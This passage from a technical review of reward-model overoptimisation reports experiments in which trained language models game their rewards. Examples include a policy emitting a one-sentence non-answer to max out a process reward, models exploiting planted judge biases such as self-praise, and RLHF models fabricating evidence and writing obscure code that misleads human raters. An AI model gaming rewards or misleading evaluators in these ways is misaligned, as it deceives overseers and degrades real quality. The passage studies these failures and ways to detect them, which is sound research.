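$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 6{,}001} = \sigma\sqrt{2 \times 8.70} \approx 4.2\sigma$$

With 3 million comparisons, the logarithm is 11.00 and the limit is about $4.7\sigma$. Ten times the data raises the limit by only half a standard deviation.

By the same numbers, 300,000 comparisons can support up to 8.7 nats of optimisation, the point where the ceiling stops rising. For best-of-n, that is about 16,000 samples. Ten times the data moves that point to 11.0 nats. Best-of-1,000 is at 5.9 nats, so the KL limit of $3.4\sigma$ applies with either amount of data. More data won't raise that ceiling, though it will probably bring a real proxy closer to it.

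The experiments agreed with the prediction that the peak gold score grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. But $\log M$ explained 99.0%, because $\log M$ only doubles, from 6.4 to 12.6, between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and over that range $\sqrt{\log M}$ is nearly a linear function of $\log M$. The results are therefore good evidence of very slow growth but weaker evidence for the exact formula, although $\sqrt{\log M}$ did fit significantly better than $\log M$ for the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise.

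Aouad and colleagues increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so they can't say how much of the gain came from more comparisons and how much from more varied prompts. They also examined the gold scores for four prompts, and none of the four distributions was close to normal. They haven't yet tested the law with human preferences or actual policy training.

The bound also doesn't predict when quality will fall. For the proxy in the proof, the expected reward always equals the expected true quality, so optimising it harder never does damage. Real proxies have errors beyond those the data made unavoidable. Nobody knows $p$ for a real dataset either, so a tester still has to find the peak by experiment. The law is useful for planning because it suggests that collecting more of the same comparisons is unlikely to raise the peak much.

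### Reward and accuracy in process reward models

In mathematics, the second measure can be whether the final answer is right. *Reward Under Attack*, the March 2026 study of process reward models, tested them at three levels of pressure. First, the researchers edited existing solutions and checked whether the reward changed when it should. Second, they used gradients to find 100 tokens that raised the reward of wrong solutions. Third, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the process reward alone, using problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition.

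| Pressure | Skywork models | Qwen model (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the solution | Reward falls by 0.02 (7B) | Falls by 0.01 |
| Adding a false assumption | Falls by 0.15 (7B) | Falls by 0.78 |
| Adding 100 optimised tokens, on new problems | Rises from 0.305 to 0.924 (1.5B) and from 0.320 to 0.377 (7B) | Falls from 0.287 to 0.245 |
| Reinforcement learning | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 3–4% (1.5B) | Reward 1.0, accuracy 0% |

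The Qwen model's reward reached the maximum within 100 training steps, because the language model had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. Yet the Qwen model looks like the better scorer in the first three rows.

Qwen's reward for a solution is the score of its worst step, which probably explains both results. The token search left the wrong solution in place, so its bad step kept the reward low whatever the researchers added. Training could remove the solution altogether, leaving an answer with no mathematics and so no wrong step to lower the reward.

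The language model trained against the Skywork reward model wrote elaborate but wrong solutions. When the researchers had another model rephrase these solutions without changing the mathematics, the average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472. Before training, the model's answers had averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain came from wording. A tester can run the same check on any reward model without knowing the correct answers.

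The gap between reward and accuracy is very large, partly because of the choice of problems. Accuracy started near zero, so it had almost no room to fall, and a model that can't solve a problem can learn only from the scorer's errors. Using problems that the starting model solves about half the time would show more clearly where reward and quality diverge.

### Legal answers and the limits of KL

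Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer yes-or-no legal questions with known answers. They used a hand-written proxy rather than a learned reward model, and rewarded only the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer. They tested three early checkpoints on 84 held-out cases.

| Training step (of 476) | Logged KL | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
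|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 0.500 |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 0.440 |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 0.333 |

Accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.33 while the logged KL stayed below 0.01, so a KL alarm with a threshold as low as 0.1 nats would not have triggered.

The KL figure needs care, however. Wahi uses a standard inequality that limits how far a KL of $d$ nats can move the average of any score. For accuracy, which runs from 0 to 1, the largest possible change is $\sqrt{d/2}$. If 0.00725 were the divergence of whole answers, accuracy could have changed by at most

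$$\sqrt{0.00725/2} \approx 0.06$$

The measured change was 0.17. Sahoo and Shenk don't say whether their KL is per token or per answer, but a per-token average would remove the conflict. Answers averaged 136 tokens near the start of training, so the KL for a whole answer would be about 136 times 0.00725, or 1 nat, which allows a much larger change. Chance may also have contributed, since the fall was 14 cases out of 84 and the model sampled its answers at random.

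The study shows that a model can be seriously damaged while a number in its training log looks harmless, but it isn't good evidence that a tiny divergence between whole answers can ruin a model.

The inequality also shows that a KL limit gives little protection. To guarantee that accuracy changes by at most 5 points, the KL over whole answers must stay below 0.005 nats, but best-of-2 sampling already reaches 0.19 nats. Above 2 nats, the inequality guarantees nothing, because it allows accuracy to fall from 1 to 0.

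Even a moderate KL leaves room for a bad exploit if the starting model already produces it now and then. Suppose it gives a stock non-answer 1% of the time. Training that raises this to 50%, and leaves the proportions of all other answers alone, costs

$$0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.01} + 0.5 \log\frac{0.5}{0.99} \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

which is less than best-of-16.

The direction of movement matters as well as the distance. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs. The proxy overrates one of them by 1, so the average overestimate is 0.33. Moving 0.28 nats away from that output lowers the overestimate to 0.15, while moving 0.013 nats towards it raises the overestimate to 0.40.

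Other divergences are more sensitive to increases in the probability of rare outputs. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), a paper on robot planners that optimise learned preferences, cites a result by Huang and colleagues that a penalty based on chi-squared divergence gives guarantees that a KL penalty can't. KL uses the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities, whereas chi-squared uses the ratio itself. If an output's probability rises from one in a million to 1%, the KL is only about 0.08 nats but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. Chi-squared would make this change detectable much earlier, though it would also increase with harmless changes.

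KL is still worth recording because it puts the stages of one method in order, and a sudden, very large value can reveal a bug or a broken model. Detecting a fall in quality, however, requires the second measure.

That measure must not reward the same features as the proxy. Sahoo and Shenk designed a score to detect answers that merely look lawyerly, but it depended mostly on length, which the proxy also rewarded. By the end of training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones. The correlation between proxy reward and correctness was more informative, and it stayed near zero for most of the run.

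The second measure should also count missing answers separately from wrong ones. Over the full run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions fell from 0.500 to 0.072, mainly because the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 90% to 11%. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, and responses had grown until they hit the limit of 256 tokens. Sahoo and Shenk can't tell whether the model had learned to avoid answering or the limit had cut the answers off. Rerunning the trained model with a higher limit would show which.

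### Testing with the method that deployment will use

Weight training, selection and prompt revision can all exploit the same reward model, but they differ in how easily they reach a given output. Weight training can make an output common even if the starting model almost never produced it, whereas selection finds a rare fault only with enough samples. Revising a prompt changes many answers, and a single added line can introduce a fault into all of them.

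Wahi compares the three using five possible outputs and two faulty proxies. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that are initially rare (3.5% and 0.5%). The other overrates a worthless output that the starting model already produces half the time. Wahi models weight training as free reweighting of the outputs, and prompt revision as a limited shift in one fixed direction. True quality starts at 0.31. The table adds some values calculated from his numbers for the second proxy.

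| Method | Rare bad outputs overrated | Common bad output overrated |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Rises to 0.67, then falls to 0.40 | Falls to about 0.09 |
| Best-of-n | Rises to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 | Falls towards 0 |
| Limited shift | Ends at 0.60 | Falls to 0.04 |

The limited shift does the least harm with the first proxy, because it can't put all the probability on the rarest output. With the second proxy, that limit doesn't protect against the fault, which is close to where the shift begins. A tester who tried only prompt revision would pass the first proxy, and a developer who then used it for best-of-1,000 would get a true quality of about 0.10. The example is arithmetic on five outputs and doesn't model the cost or difficulty of real training, but it shows that the ranking of the methods by safety depends on the proxy.

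The Qwen process reward model is a real case of the same mismatch. The test should therefore use the optimisation method, starting model and length limit that the developer will use in deployment.

This is easy to measure for selection. A developer who plans to use best-of-16 can generate a few hundred answers to each held-out prompt and compute the curve well past $n = 16$. If the second measure is still rising at $n = 64$, best-of-16 leaves some margin. If it peaks at $n = 8$, the developer should use fewer samples or a better reward model.

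For reinforcement learning, the tester needs at least one real training run, continued beyond the planned stopping point. Frequent checkpoints matter most early in the run, since Qwen's reward reached its maximum within 100 steps and the legal model had lost a third of its accuracy by step 45.

There is no convenient formula for the divergence caused by revising a prompt. The number of edited words is a poor substitute, because the length of an instruction doesn't determine how much it changes the answers. The tester can estimate KL by sampling answers under the new prompt and comparing their probabilities under the new and old prompts. The revised prompt described earlier more than tripled a judge's pass rate without improving the system's precision at finding defects, so the second measure should check performance on the task itself.

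Developers sometimes combine methods, for example by training a model on a reward model's scores and then using the same scores to choose the best of 16 answers. Testing the two steps separately would miss their combined effect. Training may increase a fault's frequency from one answer in 10,000 to one in 50, which is hardly visible in the trained model's average quality. About 28% of sets of 16 answers would then contain the fault, and if faulty answers score highest, best-of-16 would return one from each of those sets.

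## Judging outputs when there is no ground truth

The staged test needs a second measure of quality. Gao and colleagues had a gold reward model, and the mathematics and legal experiments had correct answers, but essays and advice have neither. Suppose a user asks whether to pay off a student loan early or invest the money, and a search finds a long, confident answer that cites several statistics and scores far above every reference answer. The tester has to decide whether this answer is a spurious optimum or better advice than the references.

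### Three difficulties

Some of this answer's quality is expensive to check. The comparison depends on interest rates and tax rules. An accountant could verify it in an hour, but nobody will pay for an hour's checking on each of ten thousand answers. Other faults are invisible to evaluators. An invented statistic looks just like a real one, and rereading the answer slowly won't expose it. Reasonable people also differ on some points, such as how much risk a young borrower should take.

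More time helps with the first difficulty. The second calls for either different information, such as the source of the statistic, or an evaluator who knows the subject. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) makes a related distinction between failures that a known check would have caught and failures that no available signal can reveal. Neither time nor information settles the third difficulty, because two people can agree on every fact and still give different advice.

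A small trial can show which difficulty the tester faces. One group of raters judges thirty high-scoring outputs quickly, a second group has no time limit, and a third has no time limit and also gets the sources. If the second group reaches different verdicts from the first, the quality takes time to check. If only the third group differs, the raters couldn't see the fault without the sources. If raters in the third group still disagree with each other, they probably have different ideas of what a good answer is.

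In that last case, the tester should report the split rather than force a verdict. A spurious optimum is outside the acceptable set, and an answer that half of careful raters would accept isn't clearly outside it. The tester should reserve "spurious" for outputs that nearly everyone rejects. As with the pictures of doctors, the tester should still look for a shift across many outputs, such as every answer recommending investing.

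### Human raters

Human judgement can stand in for ground truth, but optimisation can make it less reliable. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to judge the model's answer. In the second, the model wrote a program, and ten computing and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each one, which they could run and test.

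The raters judged the model's outputs from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which were which. The last column of the table covers only problems that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
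| Questions, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved the model's correctness in any of the three cases. In the first, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

The programming raters put in slightly more effort on the trained model's programs, spending 558 seconds on each, against 540 for the original model's, and writing slightly more tests. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so raters relied on tests, and its wrong programs often passed every test they wrote. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for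 the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test its rater tried.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models did improve, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward was the cause, since reinforcement learning alone didn't have the same effect.

However, the experiment is mostly about quality that takes a long time to check. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which few people can read in three minutes. The dataset's labels came from people without a time limit, so careful readers could find the right answers. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more time would have protected their raters from the trained model. They used models with 7 billion parameters, and a more capable model might produce errors that take much longer to find.

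A rater's accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor predictor of their accuracy on optimised ones. Before relying on raters to judge open-ended answers, the tester can give them optimised answers to similar questions whose correct answers are known, and count how many wrong ones they accept. Having people check fifty outputs thoroughly is usually better than having them glance at a thousand.

### Judge models

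Many testers use a stronger language model as the judge because it can evaluate a thousand outputs cheaply. The main risk is that the judge makes the same mistakes as the reward model.

Gehrmann found that language models can make similar judgements. Several models judged whether a summary was faithful to its article, and they matched the human labels 70% to 74% of the time. But two of the strongest, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with each other on 89% of the summaries.

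Suppose each of these two was right 72% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on

$$0.72^2 + 0.28^2 \approx 0.60$$

or 60% of the summaries. To agree on 89%, they must both be wrong on about 22%, which means that when one is wrong, the other is wrong too about four times in five. Some of these shared mistakes may be faults in the labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Even so, a second judge that agrees with the first adds much less evidence than a tester might assume.

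Gehrmann's smaller, specialised model correlated better with the human labels (0.59) than the best language model did (0.50). It was trained on labels for this same task, which often don't exist. When they do, a narrow judge is worth trying before a large general one.

Judges can also miss damage that training causes. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, ran the experiment mentioned earlier in which models exploited six of eight biases planted in a judge. They then tested the trained models on IFBench, which measures how well a model follows instructions that can be verified, and Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers. These are the scores of the models that learned from an instruction-following dataset:

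| Planted bias | IFBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3 | 8.5 |
| Favours particular words | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| Favours a particular format | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| Favours answers that praise themselves | 23.7 | 10.5 |

The self-praising model was the worst at following instructions but scored highest on Arena-Hard, so a tester who used only Arena-Hard would have picked the wrong model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge also gives higher scores to self-praise. However, the differences on Arena-Hard are small, and a self-praising model trained on health questions scored lower on both the health benchmark and Arena-Hard, so the judge can sometimes detect the fault.

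### Keeping the judge out of training

If a model trains on a judge's scores, those scores stop being independent evidence. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses rules as the training reward in its main experiments and reserves a large judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, for evaluation. The models received an image with a question and had to answer harmless requests and refuse risky ones.

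The judge received the image, the question, a label for how risky the request was, a reference response and the model's response. It decided whether the model's response was hacked, for example because the model refused a harmless question or gave a stock reply. The instructions included the caveat that a refusal isn't always hacking. In a separate call, the judge scored the model's responses from before and after reinforcement learning on a scale of 0 to 10.

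This design gives two rates that are easy to confuse. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of all the trained model's outputs that the judge labels as hacked. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among only those outputs that the training reward scores above the original model's output:

$$\mathrm{NRFR} = P\big(\text{hacked} \mid r(y_{\text{trained}}) > r(y_{\text{original}})\big)$$

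Suppose the judge labels 40 of 100 outputs as hacked, so the RHR is 40%. The reward rose on 50 of the 100 prompts. If 30 of those 50 outputs are hacked, the NRFR is 60%, and the reward function is favouring bad outputs. If only 10 are hacked, the NRFR is 20%, and the reward function didn't favour most of the bad outputs. The developer would then look for another cause, such as a weakness the model had before training.

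Yao and colleagues found that the NRFR was higher than the RHR for several rewards and model sizes. They conclude that training created new failures, but the NRFR alone can't show this, because the original model's output may have had the same fault. The judge's paired scores are better evidence. When they trained their smallest model on a reward based mainly on whether it refused, the average score fell by 0.98 points, and the RHR was 42.6%.

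Adding requests whose risk was unclear even to people raised the RHR to 48.1%. These requests present the third difficulty for the judge. The reference response to such a request was an answer with a short safety note, and the judge's instructions count an unnecessary refusal as hacking when the reference gives a normal answer. So at least part of the increase may come from using an answer as the reference when careful people disagree about whether to answer. A tester could check this by writing a second reference that refuses and counting how many labels change.

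The separation wasn't complete across the whole study either, because in an experiment on charts the same large model also supplied part of the training reward. The trained models, the judge and the model that wrote the references all belong to the Qwen family, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their rates may reflect the judge's biases. A second judge from another developer would be a useful check.

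### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, usually by taking their average or their lowest score. If three models score an ordinary answer 2, 2 and 2 and a suspicious one 3, 3 and −1, the averages are 2 and about 1.7. The lowest scores, 2 and −1, separate the two answers more clearly.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation both in training and in choosing among samples. Ensembles worked better when their members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. This fits the later finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models inherit many of their preferences from the language models they are built on. But even the better ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, because every member made similar errors on some outputs.

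A simple model shows why adding members doesn't fix this. Suppose each member's error on an output is a shared part $s$ plus a part $u_i$ of its own, and all these parts are independent. The average of $k$ members then has an error with variance

$$\sigma_s^2 + \frac{\sigma_u^2}{k}$$

If a reward model's error is the sum of a part shared by all models in an ensemble and an independent part, each with variance 1, then a single model has an error variance of 2, the average of five has 1.2, and the average of a thousand has about 1, because averaging doesn't reduce the shared part. Disagreement among the models depends only on the independent parts, so an output that exploits the shared error gets a high score from all of them and causes no disagreement. Adv-RM searches for disagreement, so it misses these outputs too.

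Later results agree with this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (January 2026) describes training a language model on the combined judgments of several evaluator models, without using correct answers in the reward. It reports that the combined reward was smoother than a single evaluator's. Accuracy on school mathematics problems still rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with one evaluator. The model seems to have found answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

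Disagreement among reward models is a good reason to inspect an output, but it isn't safe to skip an output just because the models agree. If the tester can use only a few reward models, varying the base models and preference data is likely to help more than adding copies with new random seeds.

### Consistency tests

A tester who can't say how good an answer is may still know that a certain change shouldn't affect the score. In a consistency test, the tester makes that change and checks whether the score moves. The earlier checks on creature words and rephrased mathematical solutions were both consistency tests.

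*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested whether reward models favour the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts that the reward models hadn't seen in training, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers with similar content, one with the keyword and one without. An unbiased reward model should prefer each version about half the time. The basic reward model preferred the version with "AI" 76.9% of the time. WARM, which merges several reward models to make the result more robust, preferred it 96.8% of the time, so merging didn't remove the bias here.

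The two answers had similar content but differed by more than one word, so another change GPT-4.1-mini made may explain part of the gap. Inserting the word into an existing answer, and deleting it from another, would be a tighter test. The tester also has to choose prompts where the word is irrelevant, because mentioning AI may improve an answer about the history of computing.

Someone has to think of a change to a response before testing how it affects the reward. *RewardExplainer* (2026) automates part of this by proposing reasons for a reward model's preferences and using altered responses to filter them. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, it produced six candidate mechanisms for reward hacking. A tester can treat these as hypotheses and test each on new prompts.

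A wrong answer may pass a consistency test, keeping its high score through every rephrasing, because the reward model overrates the mistake itself. The test also can't show how much harm a bias will do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) proves that optimisation can help one starting model and harm another, even when every statistic computed from rewards, true quality and answer features on a fixed test set is the same in both cases.

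A fixed test set gives the same results whichever language model the developer optimises, but the effect of a bias in the proxy can depend on that model. In the three-output example from the start, the proxy wrongly ranks the worst output, C, first. Hard optimisation led to C because the starting model produced it 2% of the time. From a model that never produces C, it would lead to A, the best output. A tester who finds a bias therefore still has to run the staged test to learn how it affects optimisation.

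### Internal signals

A language model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token it reads. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked whether these numbers differ between hacked and normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted a model's responses by hand into eight hacked and eight normal ones. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over each response and compared every pair of averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

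| Pair of responses | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Both hacked | 0.67 |
| Both normal | 0.75 |
| One of each | 0.45 |

A tester could use this by comparing a new response with labelled examples of both kinds. The gap between 0.45 and the other two values looks large enough to be useful, but these averages don't show how much the groups overlap, so a tester can't calculate a false-alarm rate from them.

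It is also unclear whether the hidden states contain any information that the text doesn't. In one case Huang and colleagues describe, the reward model had learned to give high scores to apologies, and the language model kept apologising. Counting the word "sorry" would catch this. A fair test would compare the hidden states with a simple classifier that reads only the words.

The labels also limit the method, because people sorted the responses and the examples include only hacks they recognised. Faults that raters can't see would end up among the normal responses. Hidden states for the same response also changed noticeably during training, so a threshold set at the start may stop working, and the tester should measure it again at later checkpoints.

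### Planted faults

Testers can't tell how many faults any of these detectors miss, because nobody has a list of the faults. They can create a list by planting faults themselves. One person trains a known bias into a reward model or adds it to the score, another runs the detector without knowing what the bias is, and they count how often the detector finds it.

Wang and colleagues used a convenient version of this. Their training reward was

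$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge sees the planted feature in the output, such as self-praise, and 0 otherwise. Because they recorded the two parts separately, they could see roughly when each model began to exploit the bonus. The detectors saw only the prompts, outputs, grading rules and total scores.

Eight detectors were tested on the six runs where exploitation occurred. The best was an agent that compares outputs from early and late in training, guesses what has changed and measures it. It detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors, which judged each training step separately, missed three of the six. They also raised the alarm in one run more than 140 steps before exploitation began. A gradual change in style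 is hard to notice in any one response, so a detector should compare outputs from different stages of training.

Finding six out of six faults is limited evidence of a high detection rate, because a detector that finds only 61% of such faults would still find all six about one time in twenty. Every run in this comparison contained a fault, so we can't estimate a false-alarm rate from it. The two runs where the models never exploited the bias would make natural controls.

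False alarms can be common. *Distill to Detect* (2026) describes audits of two language models with planted preferences, one of them for owls. In about 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias towards nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If a tester ran ten independent sessions and accepted a fault whenever any session reported one, an artefact this common would appear in

$$1 - 0.75^{10} \approx 94\%$$

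of audits. *Distill to Detect* instead counts how many sessions find the same preference. That is much safer, though the nuclear-energy report came up repeatedly in both models, so repetition isn't proof either. Running the same auditor on a model with nothing planted would show which reports it tends to invent.

A good planted-fault test also prevents the detector from finding the fault by a shortcut. In the clinical audits in *How to train your model organism* (2026), the auditor starts with ten observations of a model. Three show the planted bias, two repeat the situation with a different demographic group, and five are ordinary questions. For the racial bias, some of the ordinary questions also mention a patient's ethnicity, so the auditor can't identify the bias from that mention alone. The auditor can answer "biased", "clean" or "inconclusive" and has to describe the bias in its own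 words, which makes a lucky guess less likely to count.

Some researchers who plant faults also try to hide them. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a language model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models score highly, then trained it to conceal them. One belief was that reward models give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. *Diff Mining* compared the model's token scores before and after fine-tuning and picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language from another of the beliefs). The planted faults were a language model's beliefs about reward models, so finding them doesn't yet show that the method can find errors in a reward model.

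A detector that works on planted faults may not work on unknown ones, and Wen and colleagues have direct evidence of this. Earlier researchers had used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to detect bad programs from a model deliberately trained to write them when it saw a trigger. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%. (AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad output above a random good one, so guessing gives 50%.) Wen and colleagues tested a similar probe on misleading programs that arose from ordinary training, and even an improved version did little better than guessing.

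Planted faults are usually simple enough to describe in a sentence, and Wang and colleagues planted only one at a time. Natural faults may be mixtures that no one has a name for. A detector that misses planted faults is probably not worth using, but finding them is an easy test, and the detection rate applies only to similar faults.

### How many flags are right

A judge that catches most spurious outputs can still produce mostly false alarms if spurious outputs are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 outputs are spurious, and a judge flags 90% of the spurious outputs and 10% of the acceptable ones. It would flag 180 spurious outputs and 980 acceptable ones, so about 84% of its flags would be false alarms.

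| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Acceptable | 980 | 8,820 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,160 | 8,840 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 1,160 flags are right, or about 16%. The acceptable outputs outnumber the spurious ones 49 to 1, so even a small share of them produces more flags. Here is how the result changes under other assumptions:

| Change to the example | Flags | Share that are right |
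|---|---|---|
| None | 1,160 | 16% |
| The judge catches every spurious output | 1,180 | 17% |
| False alarms fall from 10% to 1% | 278 | 65% |
| A second judge with the same rates and independent errors must agree | 260 | 62% |
| The same, but the second judge repeats 80% of the first's false alarms | 946 | 17% |
| Half of all outputs are spurious | 5,000 | 90% |

Reducing false alarms changes the result far more than catching the last few spurious outputs does. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. The last row shows why the same judge may be good enough after a targeted search, where many outputs are bad, but nearly useless for monitoring ordinary outputs.

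The tester can also estimate how common spurious outputs are without checking every flag. If a judge flags a share $f$ of outputs, catches a share $c$ of the spurious ones and wrongly flags a share $a$ of the rest, the estimated rate is

$$\frac{f - a}{c - a} = \frac{0.116 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.02$$

When few outputs are spurious, this estimate is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate $a$. If $a$ were 8%, the same 1,160 flags would imply that 4.4% of outputs are spurious, but if it were 11%, they would imply only 0.8%. The tester therefore needs to measure $a$ accurately, using outputs that people have checked carefully.

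Optimisation can also change these rates. In the first row of Wen and colleagues' results, raters rejected 59% of wrong answers before training and 35% after. A catch rate measured on the starting model would have been far too high for the trained model, so both rates should be measured on outputs from the same stage of optimisation as those under test.

People should check the flagged outputs and also a random sample of the unflagged ones. In the example, only 20 of the 8,840 unflagged outputs are spurious. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them about 64% of the time, so a clean sample of that size is weak evidence that the judge has missed nothing.

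## Repairing a reward model and testing it again

Once people have confirmed that an output is spurious, the developer has four main options, and the choice depends on what the test found. The developer can retrain the reward model on the outputs that the search found, penalise the feature those outputs exploit, collect new comparisons on the current language model's answers, or leave the reward model unchanged and optimise against it less.

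| Test result | First response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The search ended below the reference answer's score | Improve the search | It hasn't found a fault yet |
| People prefer the found answer to the reference | Replace the reference | The reward model may be right |
| Bad answers tie with good ones | Add comparisons, or a second score, that separate them | The present score can't see the difference |
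| Several kinds of bad answer beat the reference | Retrain on them | There is no single feature to penalise |
| One irrelevant feature raises the score everywhere | Penalise it, or add pairs that differ only in that feature | The fault is narrow and known |
| Quality falls early in the staged test | Collect comparisons on current outputs | Training has moved beyond the answers people compared |
| Quality falls only well past the planned stopping point | Limit optimisation | This use won't reach the fault |

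### Retraining on the failures

Retraining is the most direct repair because it changes the wrong scores. Bukharin and colleagues retrained with Adv-RM, pairing each bad answer with an ordinary answer that scored above average, to avoid marking a poor answer as preferred. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model to guide the search for its own failures. Their method, REFORM, uses one language model trained on people's preferences, which should write acceptable answers, and another trained on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, which should write bad ones. At each step, REFORM chooses among the five most probable next tokens by the reward of the text so far, plus a term meant to keep the text fluent. It steers the first model towards low rewards and the second towards high ones.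 This produces good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high, whereas a search for spurious optima looks only for the second kind.

They ran this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already separated most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these pairs influence training most. A new answer counts as a failure if it reverses the order of its pair, for example if a new bad answer scores above the original good one. They then added the corrected pairs to the original data and trained a new reward model from scratch.

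Nobody checked the labels of the new pairs by hand. The datasets grew by 10%, which is exactly two new pairs for each pair selected, even though the search doesn't always succeed. So some of the added pairs may not be real failures. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the new answers, which seems worthwhile when there are only a few thousand.

The robustness test for REFORM measures how much the reward model's accuracy falls when answers are edited in four ways: padding them, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, accuracy fell less after REFORM than after ordinary training or another method that makes the dataset eight times larger, though REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation. These edits differ from the failures used for retraining, so the gain doesn't come only from memorising the added pairs. But four fixed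 edits are a much easier test than a new guided search on the retrained model.

The next table gives accuracy on 512 ordinary test pairs from each of two datasets about helpful and harmless answers.

| Training | Anthropic HH | PKU BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 63.28% | 68.75% |
| Original data plus failures, from scratch | 62.69% | 67.01% |
| Existing reward model, then failures only | – | 51.51% |
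| The same, with a penalty for changing its internal representations | – | 52.32% |

After retraining from scratch, the reward model judged about three fewer test pairs correctly on the first dataset and nine fewer on the second, though these differences may be due to chance. Fine-tuning it on the failures alone took less computing but left it barely more accurate than random guessing. A developer who fine-tunes only on failures to save time should therefore check the model's accuracy on ordinary pairs before using it.

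### What happens after a penalty

Subtracting a penalty takes much less work, because the developer needs no new labels and doesn't have to retrain the reward model. The penalty's purpose is also easy to explain. A penalty suits a feature that has nothing to do with quality, such as the creature words in OpenAI's case. Length is harder to penalise, because a good answer sometimes needs to be long.

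*Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one spurious feature can redirect optimisation to the others. Its main experiment trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on the same Skywork reward model that the gibberish search had fooled. The training reward was

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - p\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}$$

with $p$ set to 0, 4 or 8. Each setting had four training runs of 600 steps. TriviaQA asks factual questions that the model has to answer in its own words, while MMLU is multiple choice.

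| Measure | Before training | $p=0$ | $p=4$ | $p=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence as a predictor of correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers, as intended, but with the larger penalty ($p=8$) the model also got far more factual questions wrong and was slightly more confident. Training without a penalty left both measures about where they started, so the penalty caused the change. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the repair a success. The results for $p=4$ are inconclusive, and even at $p=8$ the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Sycophancy didn't change significantly.

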